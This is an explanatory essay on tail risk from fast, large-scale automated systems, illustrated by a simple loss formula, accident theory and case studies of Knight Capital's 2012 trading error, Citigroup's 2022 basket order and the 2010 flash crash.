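# Tail risks from automated systems that combine speed, scale and asymmetric control

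## Speed, scale and asymmetric control, and how they multiply an error

An automated system carries out a task without waiting for a person to approve each step. Examples include share-trading programs, services that send software updates to office computers, and relays that disconnect overloaded power lines. Most of their errors are minor and soon corrected, such as a duplicate payment or a web page that fails to load. Tail risk is the risk of a rare loss far larger than the usual ones. It is named after the thin tail on a graph of the distribution of losses, where the few enormous losses lie far from the many small ones. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the tail thins out so slowly that one loss can exceed all the others combined.

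How much harm a single error can cause depends a good deal on three properties of the system that makes it. Speed is the number of actions the system takes per unit of time. Scale is the number of machines, accounts or people that one fault can affect. Control is asymmetric when the power to start an action is greater, faster or held by fewer people than the power to stop or undo it.

"Asymmetric control" is a descriptive label, not a standard technical term. The nearest official wording is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Its list of traits that contribute to systemic risk has separate entries for reach, "high velocity", harm that is hard to reverse and "asymmetric impact", which means that a few actors or events can do disproportionate harm. "Asymmetric control" is used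 here to address who could have stopped them, which the chapter's term doesn't cover.

Asymmetric control covers three situations that often occur together but need not. In the first, one party acts on many others who cannot refuse, as when a software supplier changes a program on every customer's computer overnight. In the second, starting is faster than stopping or repairing, as when one command deletes a database that takes a week to restore. In the third, the people who bear the loss cannot stop the system causing it, as when a bank's customers see wrong charges leave their accounts but cannot halt the program making them.

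Large organisations made mistakes long before they had computers, but software changes how errors scale because its copies are identical. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study of weapons that would select their own targets, observes that people in the same situation often reach different conclusions. Thousands of soldiers are therefore very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake, whereas a flaw in one copy of a program is probably present in all of them.

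### The loss formula

Suppose that n systems act on the same error. Each takes r harmful actions per unit of time, each action does harm h, and T is the time to stop, counted from the first harmful action to the last. Then:

loss before the stop ≈ n × r × h × T

Repair comes on top. If putting one system right costs c, the whole bill is:

total loss ≈ (n × r × h × T) + (n × c)

In an invented example, a clerk enters wrong payments for ten minutes before a colleague notices. A hundred servers also enter wrong payments for ten minutes, but each of their entries does only a hundredth as much harm.

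| Factor | Property that raises it | Clerk | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| n, systems acting on the error | Scale | 1 | 100 |
| r, harmful actions by each system | Speed | 1 a minute | 10 a second |
| h, harm per action | None of the three; it depends on the task | £100 | £1 |
| T, time to stop | Asymmetric control | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Loss before the stop | | £1,000 | £600,000 |

If each server then needs £200 of a technician's time, repair adds £20,000. The repair cost c belongs with asymmetric control because it is the cost of undoing an action that was easy to take. Asymmetric control can also raise n, because the people affected cannot opt out.

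Because the factors multiply, modest changes in each can greatly increase the loss. If a system runs on ten times as many servers, each server works ten times as fast, and a fault takes ten times as long to stop, the loss is a thousand times larger. Three different teams could each make one of those changes without doing anything that looked reckless.

The example also shows why an average is a poor guide to tail risk. Suppose the servers go wrong only once for every 600 of the clerk's bad spells. The average loss is then the same for both, but the clerk's losses are spread over 600 incidents of £1,000 each, while the servers lose £600,000 at once, which may be enough to close the firm.

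People have the most hope of controlling T during an incident, and it has three parts, which are detection, decision and the halt taking effect. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) list four things that decide whether an operator can step in soon enough: the delay between the system's output and its effect, how visible the system's state is, how much attention people pay to it, and how easily they can correct it. Visibility and attention govern detection, and ease of correction governs the halt. The delay instead gives operators time before any harm begins. Williams and Yampolskiy add that automation tends to reduce attention and that operators who rarely take over get worse at it.

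Scharre classifies the arrangements by the person's role. With a human "in the loop", the machine stops after each task and waits for approval, so an error can run for about one action before someone has a chance to catch it. With a human "on the loop", the machine continues unless someone intervenes, and T is the time that person needs to do so. With a human "out of the loop", nobody can intervene until the task is over. Being "on the loop" can give a person less control than it appears to. Scharre calls handing a steering wheel to an inattentive passenger in fast, dense traffic "merely the illusion of control".

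The same study contains the closest precedent for the loss formula. Its "damage potential" is the harm a weapon could do before a human corrects it. This depends on the hazard of the task, the speed of engagements, the time from failure to correction, the weapon's geographic reach and the ammunition on board. Scharre then adds this up over every weapon of the same type in operation. Two existing anti-radar weapons show how much the time matters. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that an operator has chosen. The Harpy, a drone that destroys itself on its target, can circle for more than two and a half hours searching for a radar. If both had the same fault and mistook friendly equipment for enemy radar, the Harpy would have over thirty times as long to find a wrong target. Its operators can stop launching more, but they may be unable to recall those already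 in the air.

The formula is a first estimate. It assumes that its factors stay constant and do not affect each other, but neither assumption holds for long in a real accident.

Harm per action can rise as actions accumulate. A program that sells shares by mistake pushes the price down, so each sale loses more than the one before. If the first bad action costs £1 and each later one costs a penny more than the last, a thousand actions cost £5,995, compared with £1,000 if the harm per action stayed constant. Two thousand actions cost £21,990, so taking twice as long to stop nearly quadruples the loss.

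Losses can also hit a ceiling, as when ammunition runs out, an account empties, or every machine that could crash has crashed. If each server in the example could draw on only £2,000, it would run out of money after 200 seconds and the total loss would stop at £200,000. The loss would then be the same whether the servers were stopped after five minutes or ten. Williams and Yampolskiy use a ceiling like this, the most damage a malicious person could do with whatever the AI controls, and admit that it is hard to set. For a program that runs a nuclear plant's cooling, one analyst might put the worst case at a lost day of production because a backup exists. Another might allow for the backup failing and include damage to the reactor core, and a third might also allow for the containment building failing and include harm to millions of people.

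In some accidents, r and T barely matter. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike security update crashed Windows computers around the world, and much of the cost came from lost service and the repair of each machine. By contrast, the time to stop mattered a great deal for Knight Capital, the trading firm whose software sent unintended orders for 45 minutes in 2012.

Speed can also limit the loss, because a fast error is often conspicuous. If nobody notices the clerk's error for twenty working days of eight hours, the loss comes to £960,000, more than the loss from the servers. Speed is dangerous when detection is slow, or when the speed is so great that even prompt detection comes too late.

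### Cascades and common-cause failures

The formula also assumes that n is fixed at the start, which is true for only one of the two routes by which errors reach many systems.

A cascade is a chain of failures in which each one causes or worsens the next. For example, when one power line trips, its load moves to a neighbouring line, which can then overheat and trip as well. Here n begins at one and grows, so a quick halt can keep it small. A common-cause failure occurs when several supposedly separate parts fail for one shared reason, as when a hundred servers run the same faulty program. The servers don't cause each other's failures, and n may be a hundred from the first second. IADC's *Common Cause Failure*, an entry in a drilling industry lexicon, states that such failures come from a single event and "are not consequences of each other".

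The vocabulary in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), an international standard for car electronics, defines cascading and common-cause failures separately but notes that a cascading failure can be one of the root causes of a common-cause failure. For example, a failed power supply might overload a shared controller, which might then disable several devices at once.

The distinction matters most for backups. If a server fails on one day in a thousand and its backup fails independently at the same rate, both fail on the same day once in a million days. A shared fault that disables both on one day in ten thousand raises the chance of losing both about a hundredfold. A third identical server would hardly help, because the shared fault would disable it too. Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015), an entry in the international electrical vocabulary, notes that the potential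 for such failures makes redundancy, the practice of keeping spare parts or systems in case one fails, less effective.

Adding a backup is easier than showing that it shares no fault with the original system. According to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, how to show that computer-based safety systems are free of common-cause failures is still under discussion.

Cascades are less common than the famous cases suggest. *Cascading failure propagation and perfect storms in interdependent infrastructures* reports 120,000 simulations of synthetic power and water networks modelled on the city of Phoenix, each beginning with outages on transmission lines. The initial outages did not spread in 89% of the simulations. This result comes from simulated networks in one city, but it fits the general pattern of tail risk, in which most faults die out and a few spread.

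### Normal accidents and the high-reliability reply

The best-known explanation of why a few small failures grow into major accidents comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow. He developed it after the accident at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted in March 1979. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) singles out two properties, which *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to affect each other in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Tight coupling means that each part depends closely on many others, so a change in one quickly alters the rest. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine into an accident that nobody could foresee or prevent. He called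 such accidents "normal" because he thought them inevitable over a long enough time, not because they are frequent.

Three Mile Island had both properties. In Scharre's account, moisture from a leaking seal shut off two cooling pumps, and automatic safety devices responded. But someone had left a valve in the emergency cooling system closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A pressure-release valve then opened as designed but stuck open, and its indicator also failed. This sequence took 13 seconds. The operators, in a control room with some 2,000 alarms, found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and twenty minutes. In terms of the loss formula, tight coupling let the fault spread before anyone could act, and complexity increased the time to stop, nearly all of which was spent on detection.

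Perrow was also pessimistic about remedies, because he thought safety devices add their own complexity. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

The reply came from Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others, who studied organisations with long safety records in dangerous work, such as US air traffic control and aircraft carrier crews. They called these high-reliability organisations and credited their records to habits such as paying constant attention to small failures, refusing to accept simple explanations, and letting whoever knows the equipment best make the decision. According to Scott Sagan, quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), these researchers believe that a well-designed organisation can compensate for human frailty.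 That is more plausible than supposing that people are perfectly rational, which none of them does.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticize both Perrow and the high-reliability researchers. Perrow's chart placed nuclear weapons among the tightly coupled, complex systems, yet none had detonated by accident in more than sixty years. Mining ranked low on the chart, though it has always been dangerous. Perrow conceded that the chart might be partly circular because he had inferred the degree of coupling from a rough idea of how often accidents happened. Like Perrow, the high-reliability researchers classed systems as tightly coupled without defining the term carefully. By engineers' definitions, most of the engineered systems they studied are neither tightly coupled nor interactively complex. Air traffic control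 divides the sky into sectors, limits the handovers between them and keeps aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake in time. Its safety record therefore supports Perrow's diagnosis, and it offers little help to anyone running a system without that slack.

Williams and Yampolskiy relay an attempt to reconcile the theories, in which an organisation can work in the high-reliability manner for years while daily practice drifts away from written procedure. Then an emergency requires close coordination that the staff no longer know how to provide, and the accident takes the form that Perrow described. This is plausible, though it explains accidents more easily than it predicts them. Bourrier (2011) holds that normal accident theory applies to very few accidents and that the high-reliability concept is similarly narrow. *Machine Failing* (2024), on military accidents, argues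 that both theories are too limited in scope for systems that rely heavily on software.

These objections weaken Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable more than they weaken his two properties, coupling and complexity. Leveson and colleagues treat both as choices engineers make in each design, and they note that adding backup parts is among the least effective ways to make a system safe. Removing a hazard or loosening the links between parts usually works better and can make the system simpler. But tightly coupled designs are common because they are often more efficient, and the slack that would give someone time to stop an error looks like waste when nothing goes wrong.

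## Speed: Knight Capital's 45 minutes of unintended trading

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, unintentionally bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares. It took 45 minutes to stop and lost over $460 million. The most detailed account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), with which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. It paid a $12 million penalty in the first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to the market (SEC, 2013).

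The fault began on a single machine, and Knight owned the faulty router and could have disconnected it. Scale and outside control therefore mattered little at first, which makes the accident a good case for studying speed by itself.

### How one missed server led to four million trades

The program at fault was SMARS, a router that split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. Its code included an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter added up the shares traded and stopped Power Peg from sending more child orders once the customer's order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg, if activated, would keep sending child orders even after the customer's order was full.

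This did no harm for seven years, because nothing activated the function. Then the New York Stock Exchange announced a new programme for small investors' orders, due to open on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote code to take part. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, but Knight's programmers reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg, a yes-or-no setting on an order. Setting the flag to "yes" would start the new function on a server with the new code, but would start Power Peg on a server that still had the old code.

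Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written rule requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody did. The staged installation didn't expose the mistake either, because the exchange's programme had not yet opened and there were no live orders for it.

When the market opened at 9.30 on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but did not pass this information to the router. Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders, or roughly 19,000 trades per order. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. It was "short" by about $3.15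 billion in the other 74, meaning it had sold shares it did not have and would have to buy them back.

Trading on this scale moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the volume and the price moved by over 10%. The harm per trade therefore probably grew as trades accumulated.

Varma (2013), in *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, ranks the untested change of 2005 as the biggest failure and the unchecked installation, which missed the eighth server, as perhaps the least serious. That ranking seems right, because technicians will sometimes miss a server. If the counter had still worked, the eighth server would have filled 212 orders by an obsolete method and then stopped.

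### Detection, decision and halt

Knight had an early chance to detect the fault. From about 8.01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 e-mails to a group of staff. The e-mails referred to the router, SMARS, and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the market opened.

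Almost as soon as trading began, senior staff noticed a large position building up in the "33 Account", which held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The screen they used to monitor the account raised no automatic alerts and did not display account limits, so a viewer had to know the limit to see that Knight had passed it. In heavy trading, the screen also lagged and showed inaccurate figures. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new position had come from.

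The SEC did not publish a minute-by-minute timeline, so the exact length of each of the three parts of the time to stop is unknown. Deciding to disconnect seems to have taken the longest. Knight's technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and they searched for the cause while the router continued to trade. Nothing in the SEC's findings suggests that disconnecting would have been difficult, and Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one trading group that took effect when losses passed a limit.

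One attempted repair made things worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which was a reasonable guess because recent changes often cause new faults. But those servers still had the old Power Peg code, and further customer orders activated it there too. This raised n in the loss formula from one server to eight.

Knight's staff had little time to react. The firm's unwanted long and short positions came to about $6.65 billion after 45 minutes, so they grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the 33 Account but had not linked it to the software that sent orders. If it had, the account would have passed the limit in about a second at the average rate. The flow was uneven, partly because seven more servers joined during the 45 minutes, but even if the first trades came at a tenth of the average rate, the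 account would have reached the limit in about eight seconds.

The average loss was about $115 a trade, so a check on one order at a time would have been unlikely to detect a problem. Knight did have a control that kept an order's price within 9.5% of the market price, but it did not apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had. The SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. Varma doubts that this kind of criticism is fair, because code that only other code can call does not normally repeat earlier checks. He argues that it would be absurd for every routine in a program to require the customer's password again. This is a sensible rule of programming, but it doesn't fit the accident very well, because the 212 orders were valid when they entered the router and only a check at the exit could have caught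 an error that arose inside it.

Knight had also received a warning the previous year. In October 2011, one of its trading desks ran a weekend test with made-up data and was still using that data when the market opened on Monday, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not ask whether other systems might send erroneous orders for other reasons, and the SEC criticised its response as too narrow.

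### Citigroup's mistaken basket order

Ten years later, a trader at Citigroup in London entered a far larger order by mistake, and the bank lost about a tenth as much as Knight. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, the trader meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the dollar value. Each unit cost over $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion, divided among 349 stocks.

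The trader checked the total, but in a field that was wrong. The data feed that should have supplied the price was down, so the software used a price of minus one. The field then showed minus 58 million, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

A pop-up box then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority classes 65 as hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The other 646 were soft blocks, and the trader dismissed them all with one click.

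The hard blocks cancelled any order for more than $2 billion, or more than 200 million shares, of a single stock, which removed 58 orders worth $248 billion. The remaining 291 orders were each small enough to pass, though together they were worth $196 billion. A second box displayed that total, and the trader clicked "OK". Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the value of a whole basket since 2013. Its limit was $4 billion by the time of the error, so it would have cancelled everything. The London desk had only a soft block, set at $100 million, and its warning could not display the basket's value because the data feed was down.

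Further checks stopped most of what was left. Citigroup's trading system rejected seven orders because of missing data or markets closed for the holiday, and sent the remaining $189 billion to an algorithm that spreads its sales over the day. As the algorithm sold, automatic controls suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion. One of these controls suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved 15% since the order began. Citigroup had raised this limit from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, and had not reviewed it since. A 5% limit would have stopped more of the sales.

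The teams monitoring for such errors did not stop this one. The team that normally monitored the algorithm was on scheduled leave. The team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders, and searched the newswires for the reason the market was falling. A third team, whose system had filtered out nearly all the alerts, sent an e-mail about the incident 20 minutes after it was over. The trader discovered the mistake at 9.07, about ten minutes after the selling began, on seeing a position that made no sense. Cancelling the order took several attempts and another three and a half minutes.

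By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European shares outside Britain had fallen just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The bank lost $48 million. The two regulators fined it nearly £62 million in total. The PRA treated the failings as more serious because it had been warning Citigroup about its trading controls for years.

| | Knight Capital, 2012 | Citigroup, 2022 |
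|---|---|---|
| Original error | Old code left on one of eight servers | Amount typed in the wrong field |
| Unintended trading | $6.65 billion in positions | $1.4 billion in sales |
| Time to stop | 45 minutes | About 14 minutes |
| Average pace | $2.5 million a second | $1.7 million a second |
| Loss | Over $460 million | $48 million |
| Loss per $100 traded | About $6.90 | About $3.40 |

Knight lost nearly ten times as much as Citigroup. It traded only about one and a half times as fast, but it lost twice as much on each dollar and took more than three times as long to stop. Multiplied together, these three factors account for the whole difference. The comparison is rough because the figure for Knight's trading covers only the positions left at the end, not everything it bought and sold along the way. Even so, Citigroup's supposedly slow algorithm came close to Knight's pace because the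 order behind it was so large.

### Price jumps faster than human reaction

Both firms had minutes in which somebody could have intervened, but some stock market events are over before anyone can react. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden jumps. They counted a jump when a price moved at least ten times in the same direction without reversing, and by more than 0.8% in total, in under 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 jumps, about 14 per trading day. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that the king is in checkmate, and in many activities people need about a second to notice a signal and respond.

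Shorter jumps were far more common. About ten times as many lasted 100 to 200 milliseconds as lasted 900 to 1,000. The sizes of jumps lasting more than a second fitted the heavy-tailed distribution familiar from slower price movements, but the fit broke down once shorter jumps were included. Johnson and colleagues interpreted this change as marking the point where people drop out and machines trade only with each other.

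They attribute the jumps to crowding. In their model, N traders watch the last m rises and falls of the price and follow strategies from a pool of 2^(m+1). A program that has to act in milliseconds cannot study a long price history, so m is small and there are few strategies. If m is 3, there are 16 strategies, and 100 traders average about six per strategy, so groups of them buy or sell at the same moment. If m is 9, there are 1,024 strategies, and few traders share one. The typical price swing grows in proportion to N in the crowded market and roughly with the square root of N in the uncrowded one. Doubling the number of traders therefore doubles the swings in the crowded market but increases them by only about 40% in the uncrowded one.

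Other researchers have found the same kind of jump, but some explain it differently. In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) examined 5,140 jumps from four volatile months and attributed most of them to the rules for sending orders to exchanges. US rules protect the best displayed price at each exchange, but not the next-best prices. A trader can use an "intermarket sweep order" to take the best quotes everywhere and then fill the rest of a large order on a single exchange, even if better prices remain elsewhere. By their count, sweep orders caused about 68% of the jumps. Another 5% came from exchanges automatically forwarding part of an order, and the remaining 28% fitted neither pattern.

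In one of their examples, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in less than 400 milliseconds on 7 October 2008 and then immediately recovered. The fall consisted of 58 trades, the last 57 of which were marked as sweep orders. This looks more like one trader acting quickly than many programs trading at once.

Johnson and colleagues had argued that a faulty rule about crashes could not be the whole explanation, because upward and downward jumps were about equally common. This counts against rules that restrict only selling, but not against the rule that Golub and colleagues blame, which works in both directions. Golub and colleagues' sample contained 2,760 upward jumps and 2,380 downward ones. The claim had become broader by the time a journal published Johnson and colleagues' study in 2013. In *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), the University of Miami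 announced that the team had ruled out regulations and mistaken trades as causes, which is hard to accept given the evidence from order types.

The two explanations are partly compatible, though. Golub and colleagues speculate that fast traders sent most of the sweep orders, since ordinary investors have no access to them. Later work suggests that fast traders play a smaller role in starting the jumps. The FCA found that most of the firms driving extreme price moves in British shares in 2014 and 2015 were ones that trade on behalf of clients. Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025), in *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, found no evidence that high-frequency traders, who use the fastest programs, trigger extreme price shocks, but they did find that these traders make the shocks worse by trading in the same direction.

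The most recent count also suggests that speed was not the original cause. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, applied the same definition to 100 heavily traded US stocks and found 526 jumps in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Of the 2021 total, 444 came from American Airlines shares on one day in January, during a short squeeze, when rising prices force traders who had bet on a fall to buy. They conclude that the main cause is a brief shortage of liquidity, which is how easily traders can buy or sell something without moving its price much. The gap between buying and selling prices tended to widen before a jump, and the largest price moves tended to occur on little trading. Many jumps occurred just after the market opened or closed, when traders cancel a lot of orders. On this account, it matters little whether a person or a program cancelled them, since either can.

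Most of the jumps in Golub and colleagues' sample were small, and the average was about 2.5%, but a few were enormous. Shares in the exchange operator BATS began trading publicly on 23 March 2012 at $15.25 and fell to a fraction of a cent within a second and a half. BATS withdrew the shares the same day.

### How much of Knight's loss came from speed

Knight's system made nearly 1,500 trades a second for 45 minutes, at an average loss of $115 each. The error crippled the firm, which merged with a rival the following year. A clerk making the same mistake by hand, with one wrong trade every ten seconds and the same average loss, would have made 270 trades in that time and lost about $31,000.

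But the router's speed does not explain why it ran for 45 minutes. In *Brave new world*, a review for the British government, Johnson and Zhao say that a person with a big enough stop button could in principle halt a crash that lasts minutes, or even a few seconds, but not one that is over in less than a second. Knight's accident lasted easily long enough for a stop button to work. At the average rate of loss, disconnecting the router after one minute would have limited the loss to about $10 million, not much more than Knight had lost through its test data the year before. Disconnecting it after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. Both figures are probably too high, because the attempted repair increased the flow of orders later.

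A router a tenth as fast would have lost about $46 million in the full 45 minutes, roughly what the real one would have lost in four and a half minutes. In the loss formula, cutting the trading speed has the same effect as cutting the duration by the same factor, but slower trading puts a broker at a disadvantage every day, whereas a disconnection disrupts its business only when it happens.

The sub-second jumps were much faster than Knight's accident, but most ended almost immediately and did little damage. One reason is that a sweep order ends once it has bought or sold the specified number of shares, or when the price reaches its limit. Power Peg's share counter had once imposed an equivalent limit. With that counter in place, the eighth server could have traded just as fast but would have stopped once the 212 orders were filled.

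## Feedback between automated traders: the 2010 flash crash and the 2025 crypto liquidations

A faulty program caused Knight's accident, and disconnecting that program would have ended it. A market can also crash when every program works as its owner intended. One program sells to reduce its owner's risk. The sale lowers the price, which triggers sales by other programs instructed to sell when prices fall. Programs that normally buy have limits on how much they can hold, so they buy less or withdraw, and each sale then lowers the price by more than the one before.

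On 6 May 2010, a feedback loop between automated traders helped send US share prices sharply down and back up in little more than half an hour. On 10 October 2025, a similar loop in cryptocurrency markets forced traders out of positions worth billions of dollars.

### A simple model of the loop

Suppose that each fall in price triggers enough automatic selling to cause another fall g times as large. If the first fall is D, then:

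total fall = D + gD + g²D + … = D ÷ (1 − g), provided that g is below 1

The table shows what happens after a first fall of 1%. For simplicity, it measures every fall against the starting price.

| g | First three falls | Total after ten falls | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 1%, 0.9%, 0.81% | 6.5% | 10% |
| 1 | 1%, 1%, 1% | 10% | No limit |
| 1.1 | 1%, 1.1%, 1.21% | 15.9% | No limit |

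The first two falls add up to 1.5% when g is 0.5 and 1.9% when g is 0.9, so someone watching the price would struggle to tell the two cases apart, but the total falls are 2% and 10%. Small changes in g matter more as it approaches 1, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total to 20%. When g is 1 or more, the falls never shrink and the formula no longer applies. A real price cannot fall without limit, so something outside the model ends the crash. Sellers may run out of things to sell, new buyers may arrive, or the exchange may stop trading.

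*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) treats g as the product of two quantities: how far the price falls for each dollar sold, and how many dollars of forced sales a given fall triggers. For example, if selling $100 million lowers the price by 0.5%, and a 1% fall triggers another $100 million of sales, then g is 0.5. If nervous buyers withdraw until the same sale lowers the price by 0.9%, g rises to 0.9. The same initial fall then leads to a total fall five times as large, even though a 1% fall still triggers only $100 million of sales.

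The loop is older than high-speed trading. In the 1980s many large US investors used portfolio insurance, a strategy for limiting losses by selling stock-index futures as share prices fell. These futures are contracts with a set date and price that track a group of shares. The further prices fell, the more the strategy required its users to sell. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by 22.6%. A presidential commission led by Nicholas Brady laid much of the blame on portfolio insurers and a few mutual funds that sold regardless of price. Computers worked out how much to sell, but people in a trading pit carried out the futures orders by shouting and hand signals, so the loop took hours. Portfolio insurance was probably not the only cause of the crash, because prices also plunged that month in countries where it was little used.

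### 6 May 2010, minute by minute

The official account of the flash crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. It traces the crash to the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Each contract was then worth about $55,000.

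Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled share prices all day, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2.32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Daly's *The Telltale Trade* identifies the company as Waddell & Reed. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. In an earlier sale of this size, the company had used several methods that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell. This time the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

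High-frequency traders and other intermediaries bought many of the first contracts, as did arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between near-equivalent assets in different markets. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold shares, which carried the selling pressure into the stock market.

High-frequency traders rarely hold what they buy for long, and within minutes they were selling too. In 14 seconds just before the low, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. They were mostly trading with each other. This trading counted towards the volume that set the pace of the fund's program, so the program sold faster even though few new buyers had appeared.

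By 2.45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and unfilled buy orders had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, reports that several traders then sold a total of 1,100 contracts, which lowered the price by 12.75 points, about 1.2%, in roughly half a second. The contracts were worth about $58 million, about a seventieth of the fund's order. The gap between the best buying and selling prices widened from its usual quarter of a point to 6.5 points.

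At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades could take place until an auction reopened the market. The price then stabilised and rose by more than 40 points. One episode cannot show whether the pause caused the recovery or buyers were already returning.

Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had turned. Small investors' stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a chosen level, reached a market with very few buyers. Between 2.40 and 3.00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2.40. Some shares sold for a cent because the only remaining offers to buy were placeholders that nobody had expected to use. Most prices were back to normal by 3.08. That evening the exchanges agreed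 to cancel the trades beyond the 60% threshold.

### What the trading records show

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it, with a code identifying each account. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour, classing those that bought and sold all day but held little at any time as intermediaries. They called the 16 most active intermediaries high-frequency traders and the rest, about 190 on a typical day, market makers.

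The intermediaries could not have absorbed the fund's sale. The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. While the price was falling on 6 May, accounts reducing their holdings sold about 34,000 more contracts than accounts building up holdings bought. A third group, which probably included many arbitrageurs, took most of the difference. If these traders sold shares at the same time, as seems likely, they moved the selling pressure to the stock market.

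Kirilenko and colleagues also compared, second by second, how each group's holdings changed with the price. The high-frequency traders' pattern was almost the same during the fall as on the previous three days, but the market makers' pattern changed. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell further as they did.

The high-frequency traders may still have contributed to the crash. A program that sells whenever it holds too much follows the same rule on a quiet day as in a crash. On a quiet day somebody else buys, but in a crash the next program may also hold too much. The high-frequency traders also tended to trade just ahead of price changes. On the three days before the crash, they made 34% of all sales that accepted a waiting buyer's price, but 55% of the last hundred contracts sold this way before the price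 fell to the next level. They traded similarly on 6 May.

The records also contain only completed trades, not cancelled orders, so they cannot show how many offers to buy the high-frequency traders withdrew. These traders' share of trading fell from 34% to 29% on the day of the crash, but they still traded more than usual because total volume more than doubled.

### The dispute over causes

The joint report put the fund's sale at the start of the crash, but *Crash Cart*, a statement by a CFTC commissioner (Chilton, 2010), concluded that "there was no one culprit".

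The sale was the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position that year, and the steep fall followed within minutes. However, the program sold its other 40,000 contracts after 2.45, while the price was recovering. The company's earlier sale of the same size had not caused a crash. Researchers also disagree about how aggressively the program sold. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that all the program's orders waited for buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper titled *The Flash Crash*, found that only about half were limit orders, which specify the lowest acceptable price, while the rest were market orders, which sell immediately at whatever price is available.

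High-speed trading helps explain why the last part of the fall was so fast and why volume soared, but it does less to explain why the crash happened that afternoon. The same 16 accounts had traded in much the same way on the three previous days without a crash, and their combined holdings were small compared with the fund's order.

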